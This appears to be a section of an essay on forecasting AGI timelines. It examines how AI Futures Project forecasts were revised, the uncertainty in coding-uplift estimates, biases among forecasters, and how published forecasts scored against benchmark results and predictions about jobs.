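Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon is enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which a company would value so highly that it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought this would require from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about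 six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which brings a target ten doublings away another 15 months closer. Overall, his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August his group no longer relied mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that it is unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. The group now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months and that an automated coder arrives at an uplift of 20. The weak point of this method is the starting value:

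| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |

METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff may well overestimate how much their own product helps them. So even with everything else fixed, uncertainty about how useful AI is *today* leaves a range of two and a half years in the forecast date.

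A good fit to past data doesn't show that a trend is the right one to extend. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and took this as a sign of a general law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, recount that he later applied the law to thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date looks remarkably good now, but the growth in coal extraction was not evidence for it. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about the future of AI mostly because they hold different views of history, such as whether technologies keep accelerating or level off. That seems right for forecasts of 2050, but it is less true of forecasts for the next two years, because researchers can measure doubling times.

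### Steps nobody has listed

An extrapolation includes only the obstacles that someone has thought of. Suppose researchers know of three problems that stand between present systems and human-level performance. If they solve them one after another and each takes a year, the job takes three years. But suppose that half the time, solving a problem reveals another that also takes a year. The expected time doubles to six years. If solving a problem reveals another four times in five, the expected time is 15 years, although the initial list of known problems is the same in each case.

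The AI Futures Project makes some allowance for what its models leave out. In his 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland moved his model's date for a "superhuman coder" from December 2028 to 2030, only to cover mistakes and limits he hadn't thought of. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. In the August update, his colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent, partly for the same reason. The group had only recently noticed that its model left no time for retraining AI systems on newly discovered methods. These corrections are sensible, but their size is guesswork because nobody can measure how many steps a model is missing.

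### When AI speeds up its own research

Trend lines are unreliable because AI can speed up AI research. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI sped up AI research by various amounts. METR describes significant disagreement over what measured speedups would imply. Some people expect economic transformation, and others doubt that the effects would be dramatic.

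Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic that overall AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even in the most aggressive version of their model from less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. They concluded that the model was probably wrong and listed possible flaws. Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters expect it in 2027.

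Their supporting calculations give somewhat different dates. Extending the recent trend in research skill gives July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May. They say they published in a hurry and may have made errors, though probably none that would change the overall conclusion.

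AI Futures Project had also made a large revision in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that other forecasters shifted too, generally bringing their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, pushing them back in 2025, and bringing them forward again in early 2026. Good forecasters revise their forecasts in response to evidence, but if a year of news can move a date by several years in either direction, it would be a mistake to plan as though the latest one were settled.

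### Who makes forecasts, and when they learn the result

People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and a prediction that it is near makes a better headline. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* considers these the only plausible sources of substantial bias, and both make published dates too early. Money may add to the effect. Benaich has invested in AI companies since 2013, as he says in *The State of AI Report 2026*, and Hassabis runs one. The AI Futures Project wants governments to slow AI down, which gives it a reason to sound urgent, though its December 2025 revision moved its forecast later. Critics who have called AI overhyped for years also have reputations to protect. Incentives are a good reason to check a forecast against its record, but they don't show that it is wrong.

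Most forecasts of AGI cannot be checked yet. A weather forecaster learns every morning whether yesterday's forecast was right and improves with practice, but a panelist who predicts AGI in 2050 will wait 24 years for a single result to learn from. Armstrong and Sotala argued for similar reasons that we should not expect experts to be good at predicting when AI will arrive.

A partial solution is to grade a forecast's early stages. The AI Futures Project has been comparing the world with its scenario *AI 2027*, and by August 2026 it put the actual pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's. At 75 percent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Such grading is useful but not simple. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, which contained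 an error. Keeping up with the early part of the scenario is also weak evidence for the later part, in which AI does nearly all the research.

### Too slow about tests, too fast about jobs

By October 2026, many short-range forecasts of AI progress could be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Only AI company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

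Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been wrong by wide margins. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, which was more optimistic than most people's forecasts. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came out in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

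He says two mistakes made his early forecasts wrong. He thought the faster progress since 2024 might fade, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent looks tiny, but on a steady exponential trend it is as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict him. By September 2026 this website had settled five well-known predictions, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were all too optimistic:

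- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.
- **Elon Musk** predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Sam Altman** expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of code that year.

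Five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the loudest, which are likely to be bolder than average. Some of the disagreement also comes from the grading. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, but by Todd's rule it is nearly right. The Ledger also graded Hinton's remark by employment, although the remark was about how well machines would read scans. The number of American radiologists rose by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, which shows that AI had not replaced them but doesn't show how well it read scans.

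However, most of the misses were about work, while Todd's strongest examples are tests. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found a similar pattern in an earlier contest with prize money, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Revenue is an exception, since *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

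The claim that everyone underestimated the pace of AI progress holds for how well models do on tests and how much customers pay for them, but not for predictions that AI would transform a profession within a few years.

### Which forecasts have earned some trust

The best record belongs to forecasts about a year ahead, of something that a published test measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

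| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because some people answered after OpenAI had announced that o3 scored 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that this score, announced before 2025 began, already exceeded the median forecast of earlier respondents for the end of that year. The same thing nearly happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its experts expected the time horizon at 80 percent success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

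Forecasts like these are useful if readers treat them as more likely to be too low than too high. Forecasts of specific milestones over a longer period have done reasonably well on average. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had tried to date about six years earlier, and judges the overall result "just right". But an average can hide large errors in both directions, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of AGI against an agreed definition.

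According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI now matches or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well it handles less ordinary questions, including conditional ones such as how an election result would affect the stock market. An AI forecaster could make thousands of short predictions about AI research and learn quickly from its mistakes, but it would have as little feedback as people do on predictions of when AGI will arrive.

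Measuring how much AI speeds up research now would narrow the longer forecasts most. A large experiment could randomly give or deny engineers the newest models, with the same pay either way so that enthusiasts would still take part. This could greatly narrow the estimated speed-up, which now ranges from 1.04 to 4. Repeating the experiment every few months would show whether the speed-up is growing, which matters even more than its current size. Forecasters could also name and date the milestones they expect on the way to AGI, so that a forecast of 2050 would include predictions that could be checked in 2028 and 2030.

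Several of the 2026 forecasts can be checked at the end of 2027, and either result should shift opinion a little without being decisive. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving by then, while an imaginary sceptic might give it 10 percent. Its arrival would be 6.5 times as likely on Legg's view as on the sceptic's, and its absence would be about 2.6 times as likely on the sceptic's view as on Legg's. Using either result as evidence depends on people agreeing by then whether minimal AGI has arrived.
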